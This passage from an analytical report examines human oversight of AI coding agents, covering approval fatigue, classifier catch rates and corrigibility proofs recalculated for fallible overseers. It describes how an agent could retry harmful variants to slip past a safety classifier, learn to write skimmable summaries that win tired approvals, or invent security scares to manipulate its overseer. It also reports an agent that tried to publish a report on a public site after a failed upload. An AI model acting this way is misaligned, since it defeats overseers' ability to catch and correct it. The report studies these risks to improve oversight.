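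In an experiment reported in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people did some tasks alone and oversaw a web agent doing others, on websites designed to manipulate visitors. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, oversight improved avoidance of the manipulation but narrowed attention and increased mental load.

The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* monitored agents in real time, but they also set limits in advance, planned with the agent and reviewed its work afterwards.

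### The case against approving every action

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents weakens the skills it requires. People who delegate their work get less practice at it, so they become worse at judging the results. Their carelessness may also affect the agent's behavior. If developers train agents on user approvals, a tired user's approval counts as evidence of good work, and the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

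This argument is about what could happen, and the evidence for it is uneven. The claim about lost skills rests partly on findings from other uses of AI, such as writing essays. None of the experiments above measured whether supervising agents makes people less skilled over months. The training loop is plausible wherever developers use approvals as a reward, but they could correct for it by independently checking a sample of approvals.

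Mitchell and colleagues recommend improving human oversight rather than replacing it, by grouping related actions for review, requiring explicit checks before consequential steps, and planting known errors to detect when a reviewer needs a break. They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by arguing that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. The allow-rules suggest that people do adapt, though often by removing the prompts.

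In the 2026 Singapore Consensus's companion report on managing AI agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that people can't approve each action as agents carry out longer and more complex tasks, and that this kind of oversight is "already showing strain". They cite Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity, which both identify approval fatigue as a weakness, and Google DeepMind research that anticipates attacks designed to cause it. Much of this evidence comes from companies that would benefit from fewer interruptions, but Yan's results and the developer surveys give independent reasons for concern.

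Bengio and colleagues favour graduated autonomy, in which people relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable but keep them for risky or irreversible actions. Reliability is hard to prove. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, a developer needs a run of about 3,000 actions without harm. Overseers also have to recognise harm when it occurs. If they catch only one harmful action in seven and nobody checks the rest, a dangerous agent can build up a good record.

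### Keeping people for high-stakes changes

Anthropic still recommends that people carefully review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves instead of relying on auto mode, as it did in an earlier article. The classifier's errors support this advice. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. The person who made the request is better placed to judge this because they know what they meant.

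Anthropic's testers didn't have this advantage, because the project wasn't theirs. They caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so a project's owner might have caught more.

Reserving human review for high-stakes changes also saves attention. If 1 command in 100 affects a production system, a programmer who would otherwise answer 100 prompts a day has to answer only one, and could spend ten minutes on it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

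High stakes don't guarantee a careful review, though. Wu and colleagues found that developers of safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. Software also has to identify the high-stakes changes, and no person will see a change that it wrongly classifies as routine. Anthropic's results also don't include a catch rate for programmers who review a few important changes to their own systems, the figure that would test its recommendation.

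## The corrigibility guarantees recalculated with measured human behaviour

The off-switch game and Carey and Everitt's proof both assume that the human objects whenever necessary. The paid testers in Anthropic's study blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Applying the arguments to people like these gives a condition for when an agent should defer and a weaker guarantee that the system benefits the human. Both derivations and the worked figures are new to this report.

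### When a fallible overseer is worth asking

Suppose an agent proposes an action that is good with probability p. A good action is worth g and a harmful one loses L. The overseer stops a share h of harmful actions and wrongly blocks a share f of good ones, and each request takes attention worth c. The average payoffs are:

- Act without asking: pg − (1 − p)L.
- Defer: p(1 − f)g − (1 − p)(1 − h)L − c.

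Deferring is at least as good as acting alone when

(1 − p)hL ≥ pfg + c.

The left side is the harm that the overseer prevents. The right side is the value of the good actions they wrongly block, plus the value of the attention that asking them takes up. If the overseer never makes mistakes and asking takes none of their attention, the condition always holds, which is the original result.

This example uses p = 0.99, g = 1, L = 50, f = 0.01 and c = 0.05. If a good action saves a programmer ten minutes, these values mean that a harmful one takes about eight hours to repair and a request takes half a minute. The condition becomes 0.5h ≥ 0.0599, so the overseer has to catch about 12% of harmful actions for asking to be worthwhile. Asking an overseer who catches 17% gains 0.025 per action, but asking one who catches 5% loses 0.035, and the agent would then do better to act alone.

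Only h comes from measurement. The other inputs are assumptions, and modest changes to them can reverse the advice:

| Change to the example | Catch rate needed | Ask at 17%? | Ask at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | Yes | No |
| A request costs 0.01 | 4% | Yes | Yes |
| A request costs 0.1 | 22% | No | No |
| The overseer blocks 3% of good actions | 16% | Yes | No |
| A harmful action loses 25 | 24% | No | No |
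| 1 action in 1,000 is harmful | Over 100% | No | No |

In the last row, the agent shouldn't ask even an overseer who never misses anything, because the expected harm is only 0.05, the same as the value of the attention the request takes.

Hossain and colleagues' experiment with different kinds of prompt measured both h and f. With their best prompt, volunteers stopped 76% of unsafe requests and blocked 14% of safe ones, taking about 33 seconds per request. If the rest of the example stays the same, asking these people gains about 0.18 per action. Wrongly blocked actions lose more (0.14) than reading time (0.055). But half the requests in that experiment were unsafe, and people object less readily when danger is rare, so both rates would probably be lower in ordinary work.

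### How asking wears down the overseer

An agent that follows this rule starts with a fresh overseer, but its requests tire the overseer until the rule requires it to stop asking. If the catch rate falls linearly from 17% at the first request to 5% after 50, it drops below 12% after about 21 requests. This decline is an assumption, because Anthropic's figures compare different testers.

In a session of 100 actions, asking about 21 of them gains about 0.3 in total, while asking about all 100 loses about 2. If the overseer never erred, asking about all 100 would gain 45 with the same penalty per request. Most of the benefit that the off-switch game attributes to deferring therefore disappears.

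The agent in this example serves the human's interests at every step, but by the end of the session it acts without asking, even though it is as uncertain about its actions as it was at the start. In the off-switch game, this uncertainty makes the robot defer, but it is a reason to ask only if the human's answer is likely to be informative.

The agent also can't observe h directly. An overseer who approves everything by reflex leaves the same record as one who had nothing to refuse. If the agent assumes the overseer is attentive, it keeps asking and treats each approval as good evidence. If it assumes the overseer is tired, it may stop consulting someone who was reading every prompt.

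### A weaker guarantee of benefit

Carey and Everitt's proof says that the human is no worse off on average if the system is obedient and cautious and the human is vigilant. Suppose the first two conditions hold but the human sometimes misses a necessary shutdown. Let ε be the probability that shutdown is necessary and the human doesn't request it. Let D be the average shortfall in those cases, meaning how much worse it is to continue than to shut down. Then:

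1. When the human requests shutdown, obedience ensures that they receive U_off, the utility of shutting down.
2. When the human stays silent and shutdown isn't necessary, continuing is at least as good on average as U_off.
3. When the human stays silent and shutdown is necessary, which happens with probability ε, they fall short of U_off by D on average.
4. Averaging over all cases gives E[U] ≥ E[U_off] − εD.
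5. By caution, E[U_off] ≥ 0, and so E[U] ≥ −εD.

Setting ε to 0 recovers the original guarantee. If the human also stays silent whenever the harm is smaller than k, the effort of objecting, the lower limit becomes −k − εD.

In the coding example, refusing an action is worth 0 and a harmful action loses 50, so D is 50 if the prompt reveals the danger. If 1% of actions are harmful and the overseer catches 17% of them, ε is 0.0083 and the guarantee is −0.415 per action. It is −0.475 at a 5% catch rate and −0.5 with no oversight. These guarantees are lower limits. Good actions add about 0.98 per action, so the human's average outcome is still well above zero.

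That reassurance depends on D being moderate. Suppose ε is one in a million, far better than anyone has measured. The expected loss is negligible if D is 50, but it is 1,000 if D is a billion. To keep the expected loss below 1 at the larger D, the probability of a missed shutdown would have to be under one in a billion, and a developer would need about three billion cases without a miss to be 95% confident of that.

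Estimates of D based on experience are also likely to be too low. If one missed shutdown in 10,000 causes a loss of 1 billion and the rest cause a loss of 1 each, the true average is about 100,000. But someone who had seen a thousand misses would most likely have seen only the small losses and would estimate D at 1.

Carey and Everitt justify requiring vigilance with probability 1 by relating it to non-obstruction, which Turner proposed as the underlying reason to want corrigible systems. A system is non-obstructive if the human would do at least as well with it as by shutting it down, even if the human's values and behaviour changed. For changes that don't undermine vigilance, Carey and Everitt prove that a system is non-obstructive if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. To prove that no weaker condition is enough, they construct changes that make the loss from a lapse arbitrarily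 large, so their model puts no upper limit on D.

Limiting D by other means can therefore raise the guarantee more than improving the overseer does. In the example, raising the catch rate from 5% to 17% moves the guarantee from −0.475 to −0.415. If the agent backs up files first, so that a bad deletion loses 1 instead of 50, the guarantee with the tired overseer is about −0.01.

### Whether willingness is enough

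The agents that Nayebi, Hudson and Thornley describe are willing to accept correction regardless of how well the human judges. For these agents, a defender of corrigibility could fairly reply that it guarantees only a willing system, and that an inattentive overseer is a separate problem. This reply doesn't work for the off-switch game, in which the robot defers because the human is competent, and the agent in the example prefers to act alone at a 5% catch rate.

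Willingness to stop is also more useful against recurring faults than against single irreversible actions. If an overseer has a 5% chance of noticing a fault each time it occurs, they have a 64% chance of noticing it within 20 occurrences, and a willing system will then stop. This assumes that each occurrence gives them a fresh chance, which isn't true of someone who has stopped reading altogether. A single irreversible action gives them only one 5% chance.

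Another reply is that the agent could handle routine work alone and refer only rare, large decisions. This would save a great deal of attention. But when the possible loss is large, a sensible agent wouldn't go ahead without approval, so asking has to beat doing nothing as well as beat acting alone. It does so when

p(1 − f)g − (1 − p)(1 − h)L ≥ c.

If L is 1,000 and the rest of the example stays the same, acting alone averages −9. Asking an overseer who catches 17% of harmful actions improves the average to −7.4, but dropping the action is better still. Asking is better than dropping the action only if the overseer catches at least 91% of harmful actions. The larger the possible loss, the more reliable the overseer has to be for their approval to justify proceeding.

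A programmer who spends a few minutes examining one change to their own production system might achieve the required 91% catch rate. A three-minute review would raise the requirement only to 93%. Anthropic's study didn't test reviews like this, so developers can't assume a 91% catch rate.

### Making the agent responsible for vigilance

Carey and Everitt's definition requires a shutdown instructable agent to ensure that its overseer is vigilant, so it already excludes an agent that floods its overseer with prompts. The evidence about fatigue therefore doesn't refute their theorem. It is harder to see how an agent could meet the definition with real people. Sending fewer prompts wouldn't be enough, because even fresh testers missed most of the dangerous commands.

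The agent could make dangers easier to recognise, or it could avoid proposing anything the human should object to. In the second case, the human counts as vigilant however little attention they pay, because they never have a reason to request shutdown. But an agent that can reliably avoid such proposals has little need for an overseer.

Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that chooses the policy with the best task performance among those that are obedient, are cautious and ensure vigilance with probability 1. The algorithm produces a shutdown instructable agent if any policy meets all three constraints. With fallible people, perhaps only policies that do very little would qualify. A developer could relax the vigilance constraint by allowing a small probability of a lapse, ε, and use the bound to calculate how much might be lost. Limiting εD would be better than limiting ε alone, which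 would treat a missed typo and a missed catastrophe alike.

Training an agent to be neutral about shutdown doesn't solve this problem either. Carey and Everitt analyse two "indifference" methods, which remove the agent's incentive to influence whether the human presses the button. They prove that these methods produce shutdown instructable agents, or a weaker version of them, but the proofs assume that indifference ensures vigilance. An indifferent agent has no reason to exhaust its overseer on purpose, but it also has no reason to avoid doing so, and it will send sixty separate prompts if that is slightly easier than grouping them into three.

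Carey and Everitt note that, under this definition, a shutdown instructable agent might also manipulate the human into being vigilant, as long as its other actions make up for the harm. A coding agent could, for example, invent a security scare every half hour and still meet the requirement. The programmer would be watchful but misinformed, and Soares and colleagues' list rules out this kind of deception.

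### Systems that stop themselves

A shutdown-aligned system stops itself whenever it should, so the argument no longer depends on the overseer's catch rate. The bound still applies to an imperfect version, but ε becomes the probability that the system continues when it should stop. A system that recognised 90% of such cases would be far better than an overseer who catches 17%, and fatigue wouldn't lower its rate over a long session.

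Often, though, only the human knows when the system should stop. Carey and Everitt consider a cautious agent that controls its own shutdown, is uncertain about the human's values, and doesn't always shut down. They prove that such an agent can be shutdown aligned only if it ensures that the human is vigilant and then obeys them. If it can't make the human vigilant, it has to resolve its uncertainty another way or always shut down.

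Shutdown alignment therefore avoids the need for human attention only to the extent that the agent can find out what the human wants without asking. A coding agent can check whether a branch contains unmerged work, but it may have to ask whether a colleague plans to return to it next week.

A shutdown-aligned system can also fail the non-obstruction test, because it may keep following its own view of the human's interests after the human has decided they just want it to obey.

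### Agents that aim to keep people in control

Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose models whose overriding objective is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control them. In an October 2025 interview published by Wilbin, Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues against combining corrigibility with another goal, such as curing cancer, because the other goal gives the agent reasons to resist correction. He says the agent should instead obey in careful, low-impact ways and report possible problems without being asked.

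The agent in the coding example stops asking questions when the answers are no longer worth the attention they take. An agent whose only goal is to keep people in control might respond differently to a tired overseer, because it would have a reason to restore the overseer's ability to correct it. It might group its questions, suggest a break or leave the risky work until morning. This is an inference from the goal, and Potham and Harms have not demonstrated it.

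The same goal could also lead an agent to ask too many questions. If developers reward the agent for reporting problems and leaving decisions to people, more reports and more deferred decisions will look like more human control. To avoid this, the reward would have to depend on whether overseers catch mistakes, which is much harder to measure than how often the agent consults them.

Nobody had tested the idea in practice by the time of the interview, and Harms knew of no benchmarks or training runs for it. Harms also calls the strategy "extremely dangerous" and thinks slowing the development of more capable AI would be much wiser.

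### Who decides what is worth asking

Developers already instruct their models on when to ask. In September 2025, OpenAI added principles for agents that act in the world to its Model Spec, the document describing how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* compare such an agent to a consultant working under an agreed scope of work.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec requires the agent and the user to share an understanding of which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must pause for approval. It warns that repeated confirmations of trivial actions "could habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". In one example, a user asks the agent to arrange a business trip to London. The agent proposes flights, a hotel near the meetings, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, then asks for one approval before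 it books anything.

This arrangement puts the main decision at the start, when the overseer is freshest. The agreed limits can also keep working after the overseer stops paying attention. If the booking software enforces the $4,000 budget, that cap limits D however many mistakes the user misses. Other rules in the same document also reduce D. The agent should make backups before irreversible steps and prefer actions that are easy to undo, such as archiving old promotional emails instead of deleting them. Every scope must include an expiry time, after which the agent stops until someone agrees to a new scope.

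Approving the scope is the weak point. A user in a hurry can accept a six-line scope for a trip as carelessly as a single command, and a wrong line then applies to the whole job. The agent also drafts the scope, so it influences which risks the user thinks about.

Within the agreed scope, the agent still has to judge what to ask about. In an explanation of the Model Spec from March 2026, OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their side effects. An agent's judgement about what to ask is least reliable when a question would be most useful, because an overconfident agent doesn't ask and so never gets the answers that might correct it.

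OpenAI revised the document again in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* puts more weight on good judgement in situations that the instructions don't address, while the model remains faithful to human intent and oversight. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the model should check with users when it expects that they might not endorse their own request on reflection. Under a new section, the model should support oversight, correction and shutdown, and report any evidence that oversight is compromised. An overseer approving every request within a second is arguably such evidence, and if so, the agent should report it.

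The revision also moved the rule about controlling side effects from the root level, which nobody can override, to a level that users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets the change but notes an assessment by Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that the change makes little practical difference, given what users could already do. Letting people choose how often an agent interrupts them is reasonable, but the allow-rules that Claude Code users write suggest that many will use this freedom to get rid of the agent's questions.

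Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's constitution for Claude as emphasising character and virtue, in contrast to OpenAI's rules of action. A rule such as "always ask before deleting a file" is easy to test, but it produces needless questions about temporary files. A model with good judgement could skip those questions and ask only about the file that matters, but people would then depend on its judgement to learn that a file needed their attention.

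Anthropic supplements the model's judgement with fixed limits. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. A user who wants one of these has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, and administrators can add to the list. Fixed limits seem right for the most harmful irreversible actions, because they still hold when the agent is wrong about its own reliability. The agent can then use its judgement for the much larger number of actions that someone could undo.

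### When the reviewer is another AI system

An automated reviewer solves much of the attention problem. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the two-stage classifier caught 83% of dangerous actions and blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. If each check subtracts 0.001 in the coding example, using the classifier gains 0.41 per action, compared with 0.025 for an overseer who catches 17%. The guarantee improves from −0.415 to −0.085.

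Carey and Everitt's proof doesn't require the shutdown request to come from a person. If a classifier requests shutdown whenever it is necessary and the agent obeys, the human is still no worse off on average, but the proof no longer shows that the human is in control. The agent and the classifier together are a system that shuts itself down, so they have the weakness of a shutdown-aligned agent. If a programmer decides to keep the old branches, the classifier needs that information. Most of the classifier misses that Anthropic examined came from misjudging what the user had agreed to.

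Auto mode returns some decisions to people. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to manual approval. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this, and the user was asked what to do next. A question like this is a much better use of a person's attention than sixty prompts about routine commands, because the block is evidence that something is wrong.

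The agent's freedom to try another route also creates a risk. Suppose it proposes up to three harmful versions of the same action, and the classifier has an independent 83% chance of blocking each one. There is then a 43% chance that at least one version gets through before a third block restores manual approval. The true figure should be lower for an agent that usually switches to something safer, and the classifier's verdicts on similar commands are unlikely to be independent. But an agent intent on the harmful action could look for versions that the classifier misjudges.

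Corrigibility researchers are most concerned about this kind of agent, and a good record with ordinary mistakes is weak evidence about it. An agent and a classifier from the same developer may also share a misunderstanding, or even an unwanted goal. The classifier therefore has to be corrigible too, and people have to notice when it needs correcting.

The classifier's errors are harder to find than the agent's. If 1% of the agent's actions are harmful, about 1 in 580 of the actions the classifier allows would be harmful. Anthropic's testers caught about 5% of the dangerous commands that its classifier missed. At that rate, people would have to review more than 11,000 allowed actions to catch one harmful one. Specialist auditors with enough time should do much better, but even a perfect auditor would have to read about 580 allowed actions to catch each harmful one.
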